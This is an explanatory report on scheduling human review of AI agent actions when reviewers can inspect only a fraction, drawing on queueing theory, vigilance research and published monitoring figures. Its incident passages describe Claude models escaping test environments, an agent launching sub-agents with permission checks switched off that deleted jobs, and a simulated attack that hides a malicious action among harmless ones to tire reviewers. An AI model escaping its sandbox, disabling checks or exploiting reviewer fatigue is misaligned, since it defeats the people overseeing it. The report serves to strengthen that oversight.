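# Scheduling human review when only a fraction of AI outputs can be inspected

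## What a review queue is and when outputs are starved of review

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, write to customers or move money. It works through a task in many steps with little human help. Companies that use agents generally want people to review some of the agents' actions, to catch errors and misconduct before they do damage or soon after. But agents take actions faster than people can read them, so someone has to decide which actions a person will read and in what order. Those decisions make up a review schedule, even if nobody has written it down.

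Tax offices and factory inspectors dealt with the same shortage long before AI agents existed, and much of the useful theory comes from work on their problems and from the mathematics of waiting lines. In this report, an *item* is one action or output that a person could review. A *category* is a named group of items, such as payments or code changes, that the schedule treats alike.

### How an output reaches a reviewer

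The strictest arrangement is approval in advance, in which the agent proposes an action and stops until a person allows or refuses it. If the person refuses a payment, the money never leaves the account. The agent, and anyone who needs its work, must wait for as long as the request sits unread. Approval therefore suits actions that are rare, high-stakes and hard to undo.

Software can also stop an action before a person reviews it. After Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic built a classifier, a model that sorts behaviour into permitted and suspect, to monitor its test environments in real time. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), when the classifier detects an attempt to escape the environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Because the action has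 already been blocked, a slow human review does little more than delay a test.

Review after the fact lets the agent work without interruption. The industry calls this offline monitoring, a term used in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The reviewer cannot prevent the first harm, but can reverse a change, shut an agent down or fix whatever let the mistake through. How much the reviewer can still do depends on how soon the review happens, and GovAI sensibly asks companies to publish the time between an attack and its detection.

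A reviewer may read everything in a small category or a random sample of a large one. At the AI companies that have published their methods, people mostly read what an automated check has selected. GovAI describes an arrangement in which a separate AI model, called a monitor, reads the transcript of an agent's work and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge what it flags and decide what to do. Most flags may be false alarms, and when there are too many for people to read, a second filter has to reduce the number.

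### How much reaches a person

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives unusually exact figures for such a system. One monitor reads all of the model's output when it reasons at length inside one of the most common agent scaffolds (a scaffold is the software that lets a model act as an agent). Another, which also reads the prompts, covers 25% of the potentially impactful actions in the most common coding scaffolds, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and, though not consistently, 0.02% of all traffic. Second-stage filters then remove common kinds of false alarm and rank what is left. Although the company's staff use agents all the time, researchers then read about 50 trajectories a week by hand (a trajectory is the whole sequence of steps an agent takes on one task).

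By Mowshowitz's reading of the report's test results, the second filtering stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discards most of the true ones. GovAI had this danger in mind when it complained that Anthropic published how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts the company constructs to contain harmful actions, but not how many of those transcripts reach a human.

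OpenAI has gone further towards complete monitoring by machine. It used GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and sent the more severe cases to a person within 30 minutes. The 99.9% includes traffic that no person reviewed. From here on, *coverage* means the share of a category's items that a person reviews, so a category can have a monitor on every item and still have coverage close to zero.

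Even after flagging, there can be too many outputs for people to review. In its alignment assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. The first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, which Anthropic then gave to Claude to review. At one minute per transcript, one person would have needed about 153,000 hours, or about 77 working years, to read them.

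Human reviewers can become the bottleneck even when flags arrive steadily. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains its models, faster than its systems could vet them. A human had to adjudicate every flagged environment, and by Anthropic's account the defects "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". Partly for this reason, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the process. Stopping new arrivals relieves an overfull queue, but a business that depends on its agents cannot do this often.

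### Queues, load and Little's law

*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) defines a queueing system as a set of discrete items that arrive at some rate, may form one or more queues, receive service and leave. In review, the service is a person reading and judging an item. The *arrival rate*, λ, is how many items arrive per hour or per day. The *service time* is how long a reviewer spends on one item, and its inverse, the *service rate*, μ, is how many items one reviewer can finish in an hour.

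*Load* compares the two. Wu (2026), in lecture slides for a course at MIT, gives the formula for a queue with c servers:

ρ = λ / (cμ)

Dividing the minutes of review that arriving items need by the minutes of careful review available (the *review capacity*) gives the same load and is often easier. If one reviewer receives 12 items an hour and each takes 4 minutes to review, the items need 48 of every 60 minutes, so the load is 0.8.

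A queue forms even so, because items do not arrive at even intervals. If three come in together, the third waits 8 minutes before anyone opens it. Little's law connects the length of the queue with the time people or items spend in it:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of items in the system, both waiting and under review, and W is the average time an item spends in the system. If items in the example spend 20 minutes in the system on average, L is 12 per hour times a third of an hour, or 4 items.

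A small example shows why the law is true. Three items arrive during one hour, stay for 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and all leave before the hour ends. Together they spend 60 item-minutes in the system, so the average number present over the 60 minutes is one. The arrival rate is 3 per 60 minutes and the average stay is 20 minutes, so their product is also one. The two results match because both sides of the equation count the same item-minutes. John Little stresses in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* that the relation is numerically exact over a finite period, which matters to managers because they can only observe finite periods.

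In practice, the law lets a team calculate any one of the three quantities from the other two. *Little's Law* (2026), an online tutorial, notes that the arrival rate and the number of items in the system are enough to calculate the average time an item spends there, without timing individual items. If a team has 60 open items, 12 more arrive each hour, and the queue length is steady, items spend an average of five hours in the system.

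But the law gives only the average wait. It holds whatever order the items are reviewed in, so it can't show which items wait longest. An average of 20 minutes over 12 items may mean that each waits about 20 minutes, or that eleven wait 5 minutes and the twelfth waits over three hours.

If arrivals rise to 18 an hour, they need 72 minutes of reading every hour, a load of 1.2. The reviewer finishes only 15 an hour, so the queue grows by 3 an hour, 24 in an eight-hour day, and 480 in twenty such days. It never levels off. In the tutorial's terms, both L and W become infinite.

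According to Wu's slides, a queue with unlimited room is stable if and only if the load is below 1, whereas a queue with limited room is always stable. That stability doesn't ensure that AI outputs get reviewed, because a queue with limited room stays short by turning arrivals away, and nobody reads the outputs it turns away. If the agent has already acted, the result stands without review. If the agent needed approval first, the action must either go ahead without it or not happen.

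When the load is below 1, every item is eventually reviewed, and the order of review only affects how long each one waits. Above 1, the order determines which items are reviewed at all. At a load of 1.2, a sixth of the review work will never be done, and the schedule can only determine which sixth. A company can avoid this choice by hiring reviewers, generating fewer items, or reading each one faster, though hurried and tired reviewers miss things. If it does none of these, it is choosing which items to leave unread, perhaps without meaning to.

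### A running example

Each day, a hypothetical company's agents take 20,000 actions in five categories, and its reviewers have 1,500 minutes for careful reading. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Category | Items a day | Minutes each | Chance of being bad | Harm if bad | Minutes to review all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Production changes | 100 | 6 | 0.5% | 100 | 600 |
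| B. Payments | 800 | 3 | 1% | 20 | 2,400 |
| C. Customer messages | 4,000 | 1.5 | 1% | 2 | 6,000 |
| D. Code changes | 1,000 | 10 | 2% | 10 | 10,000 |
| E. Internal edits and queries | 14,100 | 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 14,100 |
| **Total** | **20,000** | | | | **33,100** |

A production change alters the live systems that customers use, while a code change goes into the company's software before release. Harm is measured relative to one bad internal edit, and a bad production change does a hundred times as much damage. Multiplying the number of items of each type by their chance of being bad gives a total of about 83 bad items on an average day. Nearly half of these are customer messages, and only one bad production change turns up every two days.

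Reviewing everything would take 33,100 minutes, or about 552 hours, a day, and only 25 hours are available. The load is therefore about 22, which means that reviewing everything would take about 22 times as many reviewers. Even if they lose no time, the current reviewers can do only 4.5% of the reading.

The example assumes for now that the *catch rate*, the probability that a reviewer who sees a bad item recognises it, is 1, and that a bad item does no harm once a reviewer recognises it. Under this simplification, every failure in the example comes from the schedule. Real reviewers have lower catch rates. When Anthropic investigated its flawed training environments, it found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives.

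### Three senses of starvation

In computer science, a job starves when it waits indefinitely because the system always serves other jobs first. People who say that outputs in a review queue are starved may mean this or either of two other problems, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged.

**An item waits without limit.** If the company's reviewers always open the newest item, as is natural when the latest alert sits at the top of the screen, an item that isn't opened soon after it arrives gets buried under later ones. At a load of 22, the later ones never stop coming, so a suspicious payment from Monday may never be reviewed, even though the reviewers read other payments every day. Reviewing the oldest item first would end the starvation, because no item could overtake one already in the queue, but the overload would remain. Every item would eventually be reviewed, almost always too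 late to matter. After thirty days, the backlog would be 948,000 minutes of reading, and a new item would wait 632 days.

**A category gets no reviews.** If the company told its reviewers to take code changes first, they would read 150 of the 1,000 that arrive each day and then run out of time. They would never reach payments or production changes. If the software discards unread items at midnight, no item waits more than a day, so the average wait is short even though four of the five categories have zero coverage. Counting completed reviews in each category would reveal this kind of starvation, but tracking the age of the oldest open item would not.

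Sampling at a very low rate can have the same effect unintentionally. Anthropic's lowest rate was 0.02%, which the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document, lists as the rate for all traffic that no other rule catches. At that rate, a category of 1,000 items a day would send one item to the automated monitor every five days on average. Since only about 50 trajectories a week reach a human reader, months could easily pass without a person reading anything from that category.

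**A category never enters any queue.** Reviewers then have no chance to select its outputs. The same blog post describes a case at Anthropic. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of sensitive computers. The company neither logged this employee's AI use nor covered it with its automated offline monitoring. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out when they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

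The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a far larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, a software setting meant for internal use disabled both the safety classifiers on Anthropic's human feedback platforms and the logging of flags. Traffic that should have been flagged therefore never reached a reviewer, and could be found later only by going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic has since widened its monitoring of internal agents, and said at the end of August 2026 that the monitoring had been extended to most other forms of their use.

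An absent category also makes the queue look healthier than it is. If the example company forgot to send its internal edits and queries for review, its measured load would fall from about 22 to under 13, and the queue's own figures would not show that 14,100 actions a day were missing.

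## Measuring how much reviewing people can do

The running example's load of 22 is based on 1,500 minutes of review capacity. Suppose the company employs five reviewers for eight hours a day, or 2,400 minutes in total. Each reviewer spends 180 minutes on meetings, breaks, writing up findings and getting context from colleagues, which leaves 300 minutes of reading per person, or 1,500 in all. If the company counted all paid hours as capacity, it would calculate a load of about 14.

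New York already limits how many cervical smears laboratory staff may screen according to the hours they spend examining slides. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), which prints the existing standard beside proposed revisions, sets a cap of 80 gynaecological slides per person in 24 hours. For anyone who examines slides for less than eight hours, the limit is hours × 80 / 8, so someone who spends four hours at the microscope may examine 40.

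Minutes measure effort, however, and a company wants reviewers to find bad items. The number they find is

expected catches = items reviewed × share that are bad × catch rate

If the reviewers in the example spend the whole day on payments, at three minutes each, they read 500 of the 800. About five of those are bad, and at a catch rate of 0.8 the reviewers stop four. Their manager could have them read all 800, including all eight bad payments, by cutting the time to just under two minutes each. But if hurrying lowered the catch rate to 0.5, they would still stop only four. If the rate fell below 0.5, they would stop fewer bad payments than before, despite higher coverage.

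Research on patent examiners, cited by Naito (2026) in *Flow-by-Flow*, provides some evidence that hurrying has this effect. When promotions reduced the hours examiners were allotted for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were on average less valid.

### What people catch when an agent asks permission

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that directly measured catch rates for agent actions. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. In auto mode, a classifier judges the commands instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

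A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the test and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six it allowed a command that the tester had refused.

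Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the natural explanation, but it's unclear from the published account whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random, and people who approve everything quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

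In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A high rate is expected because most of the commands are harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. The same Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so people evidently do push back on some kinds of request. However, the 39% figure doesn't measure how often they catch unsafe plans, because a user may reject a safe plan if they wanted something else.

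Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to welcome the result. The testers had none of their own code at stake, and they answered the prompts while doing another job, which a dedicated reviewer would not be. So 13.6% would be a poor guess at the catch rate of the example company's five reviewers, but it is still a reason to measure that rate rather than assume it is near 1. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people for constant approval fails. But he points to the 11% of commands that the classifier missed and wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

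Review fails partly because of what people are shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports of file problems involving AI agents partly to user review. In 80 of these, the user had turned off approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command without its effects. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

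Reviewers' own estimates of their catch rate aren't reliable either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced silent defects, which cause no visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their answers, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The time saved increases how much people can review, but their added confidence isn't evidence that they catch more errors.

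### Rare targets and long watches

Most items in a review queue are fine, and people are bad at finding things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, reports that making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes one simulated baggage search in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

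Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested why people miss rare targets. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for 27 of them and in half for the other 33. The first group missed a larger share of the Ts that appeared. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. Caruso and colleagues put more weight on a shift in judgement, in which people demand more evidence before calling something a target as targets become rare. If mind wandering is the cause, more varied work might help, whereas reviewers who have become too ready to pass items need to see more bad ones.

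In the running example, about 0.4% of all actions are bad, and only code changes have a rate above 1%. The experiments in the meta-analysis used low rates between 1% and 30%, so most of the example's queue is at or below the bottom of the tested range. Reading a payment record is also a different task from spotting a T, so the effect may not carry over. If it does, an automated filter that raises the share of bad items reviewers see to, say, 10% helps in two ways, because each minute of review covers more bad items and reviewers are more likely to recognise them. Seeded items can also help, but Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that they must closely resemble the real targets.

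The evidence on long watches is more mixed than workplace rules suggest. In classic studies, Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers spend two hours watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and their performance dropped after half an hour. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by a break from the images of at least 10 minutes.

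*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same decline in real work, using 360 experts' readings of mammograms from 1.07 million women. Cancer detection did not change across 200 consecutive cases. The readers sped up from about 74 seconds a case to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Less than 1% of the women had a cancer that screening detected, so the rarity of cancer alone did not produce a decline in detection over the session.

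These readers were specialists who chose their own pace and breaks. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a similar result from a four-month field study at a European airport, where screeners could work for up to an hour at a stretch. Their hit rate fell with time only when they analyzed many images per minute. Buser suggests considering sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, and reports marked differences between individuals. These findings are a reason to limit the pace of agent review at least as strictly as the length of a session, and to measure each reviewer separately.

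### A simulation of tiring reviewers

If reviewers do tire, sending them more items can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this. A guard, meaning software that scores each proposed action for risk, lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the others to a person. The person's reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

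Turan ran 125 hand-labelled actions through the model and varied the share that the guard escalated. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through when everything is escalated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

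If the guard escalates too few actions, dangerous ones run without human review. Escalating too many uses up the reviewer's attention on routine actions before the dangerous ones arrive. In all three cases, escalating everything does worse than the best intermediate rate.

This is a simulation, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve without fitting it to data from people. Assuming that reliability falls with every extra review nearly guarantees a result like this. The mammography readers showed no such decline. Anthropic's testers did, but they began at 17%, far below the perfect reliability that the formula assumes for a fresh reviewer.

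The rates of 64% to 72% also come from an unusual set of actions. Turan deliberately weighted it towards hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. The rates therefore don't show that two-thirds of actions should go to a person when only one in 240 is bad, as in the running example. The labels are also one author's judgement. A catch rate is meaningful only if reviewers agree on what they should catch, but three language-model personas standing in for reviewers agreed only moderately on which actions were risky (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

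Under the same formula, an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. Turan simulated this with C at 25. A guard that escalates 88% of routine actions sends the reviewer 44 of the first 50, and by then the malicious action has a 40% chance of approval. That chance approaches 80% as the attacker adds more harmless actions. With a guard that escalates only 26%, the chance stays at zero until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions, then rises to the same maximum by about 250. Escalating less therefore forces the attacker to add more harmless actions but doesn't prevent the attack.

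### More staff and faster tools

Hiring is the obvious answer to a shortage of capacity. Naito shows why it may not last, starting from the condition for substantive review:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reviewer time that each one needs, and C the reviewer time available (not Turan's count of reviews). This is the requirement that load stay at or below 1. Naito then lets the work, V × L, grow by a fixed percentage g each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount. Compound growth eventually overtakes any straight line. With constant capacity that starts at s times the work, the time until overload is

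t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

Doubling review capacity adds ln(2) / ln(1 + g) years before the work exceeds it, where g is the annual growth rate of the work. At 30% growth, that is 0.693 / 0.262, or 2.6 years. A permanent 95% cut in the work adds only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth does more because it changes the denominator. Going from 30% to 15% multiplies the remaining time by nearly 1.9.

The same arithmetic applies to coverage at the example company, which is already overloaded. If it hired five more reviewers, its reviewers could read 9% of the work instead of 4.5%. With the work growing 30% a year, coverage would fall back to 4.5% in 2.6 years.

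The theorem is sound, but applying it depends on growth rates that Naito assumes, and Naito calls the constraint itself an uncalibrated hypothesis. The argument is also meant for institutions such as patent offices and journals, where anyone may submit. A company chooses how many agents it runs, so it can cap the amount of work to review, which a patent office can't easily do. If review capacity also grows exponentially, overload occurs only when the work grows at a faster rate.

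AI tools for reviewers might supply that kind of growth. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a case in which such help shortens the average task but lengthens the queue. Without AI, each task takes a team about an hour, with little variation. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking a draft. In 85% of cases, no further work is needed. In the other 15%, the check misses an error that later takes more than two hours to correct, on average. The mean task time falls from 1 hour to 0.85, but the times vary far more.

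When tasks arrive at random, the average wait before anyone starts on one is

wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × m

where m is the mean time per task, ρ the load, and c² the variance of the task times divided by the square of their mean. In the example c² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If one task arrives every two hours, the wait is 33 minutes without AI and 42 with it, because one long correction holds up everything behind it. The advantage reverses at about 0.76 tasks an hour. At 0.9, the unaided team is so close to overload that tasks wait nearly five hours, against just over three with AI.

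AI can fix an overloaded queue only if checking and expected correction together take less human time than doing the task unaided, and only if people use AI for enough of the tasks. In an illustrative case where 1.1 tasks arrive an hour, about 61% would have to go through the AI. A review team can get its own numbers by recording the total human time per item, including later corrections, and how much that time varies.

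Bartolucci and Vivo also work out how a rational reviewer responds to a growing queue. Each minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so the reviewer checks only the more suspicious drafts and spends less time on each. The catch rate can therefore fall as the queue grows, even if reviewers aren't tired.

### Whether people should review at all

For routine permission prompts, there is a strong case for leaving review to Anthropic's classifier, which caught 89% of dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. The testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share stopped from 89% to 89.6%, but it would have interrupted everyone constantly.

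Data from real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

But the experiment tested people on a task that suits software, a long run of short prompts in the middle of other work, rather than on one important decision with time and context. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which are category A in the running example. Its auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, so people receive cases that the software could not settle.

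A classifier also needs outside checking. When Apollo Research, an outside company, attacked auto mode with synthetic harmful actions, the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7%. Permission rules leave another gap. Practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* that agents can stay within their permissions and still do more than anyone asked. Judging whether an agent has done too much requires knowing what the user wanted, and the user is well placed to say.

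Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that safety frameworks and regulations require human oversight now, while the claim that better-aligned AI will make it obsolete relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They worry most that the people who still oversee AI will get worse at it. Someone who only approves an agent's work gets less practice at doing it and loses track of the details needed to notice a fault. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce whatever a tired person accepts.

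Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from developers' own accounts, so a company can't use it to predict how fast a reviewer's skill will fade. Several of its remedies are easy enough to adopt anyway. Reviewers can rotate between tasks, take enforced breaks, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Managers can watch for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work just to look good on the measure.

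It therefore makes sense to give software the high-volume decisions and reserve people for the few where they have something to add. That makes it more important to know how many of those decisions a person can make well.

### Setting a daily cap for each reviewer

Cervical screening offers a usable model. The US federal rule quoted by ASCT (2012), a cytology society, bases each screener's limit on that person's performance. It sets 100 slides a day as an absolute maximum, which laboratories must not use as a performance target. A company reviewing agent actions has no equivalent number to borrow, so it has to find its own:

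1. Record how many minutes each reviewer spends reading on ordinary days, leaving out breaks, meetings and correction work. In the running example the answer is 300.
2. Time careful reviews in each category, and keep the spread as well as the average. Three hundred minutes is 100 payments at three minutes each, or 30 code changes at ten.
3. Measure each reviewer's catch rate with seeded items. Buser estimates that airports need about 100 planted threats per screener for a reliable figure, so a small team will have to collect results over weeks or months. Meanwhile, have a second person re-examine some of the items that each reviewer passed. New York's health department requires this for 10% of the slides that a cytotechnologist judges negative.
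4. Compare the catch rate early and late in the day, and at slow and fast paces. Set the cap just before the point where it drops, and limit the pace too. If there is no drop, the minutes from the first step are the cap.
5. Reduce the cap in proportion for anyone who spends part of the day on other duties. When a reviewer reaches it, record the remaining items as unreviewed. Never let them pass as approved.
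6. Add the caps together to get the review capacity, and repeat the measurements at least every six months, or sooner if the tools or the agents change. If all five reviewers in the example began to miss more after 240 minutes, capacity would be 1,200 minutes instead of 1,500, and the load would be nearly 28.

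## Listing every category of output and deciding what enters the queue

Suppose the company in the running example guarantees each category a minimum of 20 reviews a day, called a *floor*. The floors protect production changes, payments and the other three categories in the table, but not a sixth kind of output that nobody listed. The company therefore needs a complete list of categories before it sets any floors. The review tool can't provide that list because it shows only the outputs that have already reached it.

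### The gap at Anthropic

A company can overlook a large volume of output. For eleven months, one setting on Anthropic's human feedback platforms disabled both the biological-weapons classifiers and their logs. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges in that time. Most could hold open-ended conversations with a model. Outside vendors had vetted them, many with screening that Anthropic now considers too weak to stop a would-be attacker.

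The Next Web does not explain how Anthropic noticed the gap. In April 2026, the month the gap closed, an outside tip led the company to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw on the same platforms to get an API key, the credential that lets software call a model. The article doesn't connect the tip with the missing classifiers.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything people had written on the platforms in those months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and 62 came from other use. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

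That is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 missed little. The random sample came from red-teaming transcripts the model had flagged or testers had produced, and The Next Web doesn't mention humans reading the far larger number that the model passed. Anthropic concluded that other, similar gaps were now more likely. Its February 2026 risk report didn't cover the feedback platforms, and the company has since raised the report's risk rating from "very low" to "low".

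Anthropic had a similar problem when it investigated the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find these transcripts, and the agent missed a set. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in among them. The company began the search of 481 million transcripts described earlier only after this discovery, and found no further cases as serious.

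### Building the list from logs

An agent's action takes effect in another system, which usually keeps its own record. The example company can count its agents' actions from those records, without relying on the agents or the review tool.

| Category | Record to count |
|---|---|
| A. Production changes | History of the deployment system |
| B. Payments | Ledger of the bank or payment processor |
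| C. Customer messages | Sent log of the mail or chat server |
| D. Code changes | Merge history of the code repository |
| E. Internal edits and queries | Audit logs of file stores and databases |
| F. Everything else | Agent activity that fits none of the above |

Category F matters most when something changes. If a team gives its agents a new tool for booking travel, the bookings go into F on the first day and share its floor. When one kind of action makes up much of F, the company can give it its own category. Software should assign each action to a category based on the system the action touched, because agents may mislabel their work and so influence how closely it is reviewed.

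The company also has to check every day that what happened matches what the review system received. For each category,

missing = logged − reviewed − waiting − deliberately left out

Suppose the payment ledger shows 830 payments by agents in one day. The review system shows 100 reviewed, 20 waiting and 680 left out under the company's rules, which adds up to 800. The other 30 might come from a refund tool that nobody connected to the queue. The total for all outputs wouldn't reveal this, because 30 missing items are easy to overlook among 20,000.

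The two counts must come from independent systems. If Anthropic had compared the flags its platforms recorded with the flags its staff reviewed, both totals would have been zero and the fault would have stayed hidden. Comparing the exchanges that took place with those the classifiers checked would have shown 133 million exchanges and no checks. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's document, recommends keeping the log running whether or not blocking is switched on. It also suggests that a separate service issue a receipt before each request goes ahead, recording the task's identifier and configuration version, so that software can match receipts against completed work. These are one engineer's suggestions and come without test results, but they address the fault that Anthropic described.

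Reconciliation can't find an action that left no record anywhere. The agent that deleted jobs on Anthropic's sensitive cluster had worked outside both logging and monitoring. A rougher check may still help. If the company's bill for model use is 10% higher than the cost of its logged transcripts, it is probably running agents that aren't on the list.

Some omissions are intentional. Anthropic excludes certain non-coding uses from offline monitoring, though it logs most of them. It also skips steps in which the model calls no tool, on the grounds that such steps can't do direct harm. Mowshowitz objects that a model can use those steps to plan or to try to persuade its user. He would give every output a small random chance of inspection, however harmless it seems. Random inspection at a low rate takes little effort and tests the assumption behind the exclusion, so an excluded category should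 stay on the list and get at least an occasional review.

### How finely to divide the outputs

Each category added to the list makes the floors smaller. If people can do B reviews a day and there are K categories, an equal floor for each can't exceed B/K. In the running example, one review from each of the original five categories takes 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 10 + 1, or 21.5 minutes. Reviewers can complete 69 of these rounds in 1,500 minutes, so B is 345 and the largest equal floor is 69 reviews a day per category, which leaves almost no time for anything else.

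If the company split its outputs into 200 categories by team and tool, with the same mix of review times, the limit would fall to 1.7 reviews a day. In a category where 1% of items are bad, reviewers who read 69 a day find a bad one about every day and a half, but at 1.7 a day they would need almost two months.

Broad categories can hide a small group of outputs with a high error rate. Eight of the 800 daily payments are bad. Suppose 20 of the 800 are refunds to newly added bank accounts, and six of these are bad. Reviewers who read 69 payments at random would see fewer than two such refunds on an average day, and none on about one day in six. They would spend 207 minutes to find an average of 0.7 bad payments, and would correctly conclude that about 1% of payments are bad. If these refunds had their own category, reviewers could read all 20 in an hour and find all six bad ones.

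Nested categories are a workable compromise. The company keeps the five broad categories, each with a floor of 20 reviews a day, and divides each one into 40 small categories. It guarantees at least one review of every small category every seven days. This takes 40/7, or about six, of the broad category's 20 daily reviews, and leaves about 14 to spread across the whole broad category. Reviews of small categories count towards the broad category's floor, so guaranteeing them for all 200 doesn't increase the total number of reviews.

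One review a week will quickly reveal a problem only in a category where many items are bad. If 30% of a small category's items are bad, reviewers will on average find one in a little over three weeks. If 1% are bad, it takes nearly two years. After the first bad item, the company can raise that category's minimum number of reviews for a while. It can also merge small categories that keep producing the same results. Splitting a category makes sense when the share of bad items, the harm they do or the time they take to review varies widely within it, but not merely because the organisation chart lists another unit.

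### Deciding what to admit

At a load of 22, most items on a complete list will never reach a reviewer. *Admission* is the decision whether to place an item in the queue or let the software's judgement stand. Social media platforms make this decision on a huge scale. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer.

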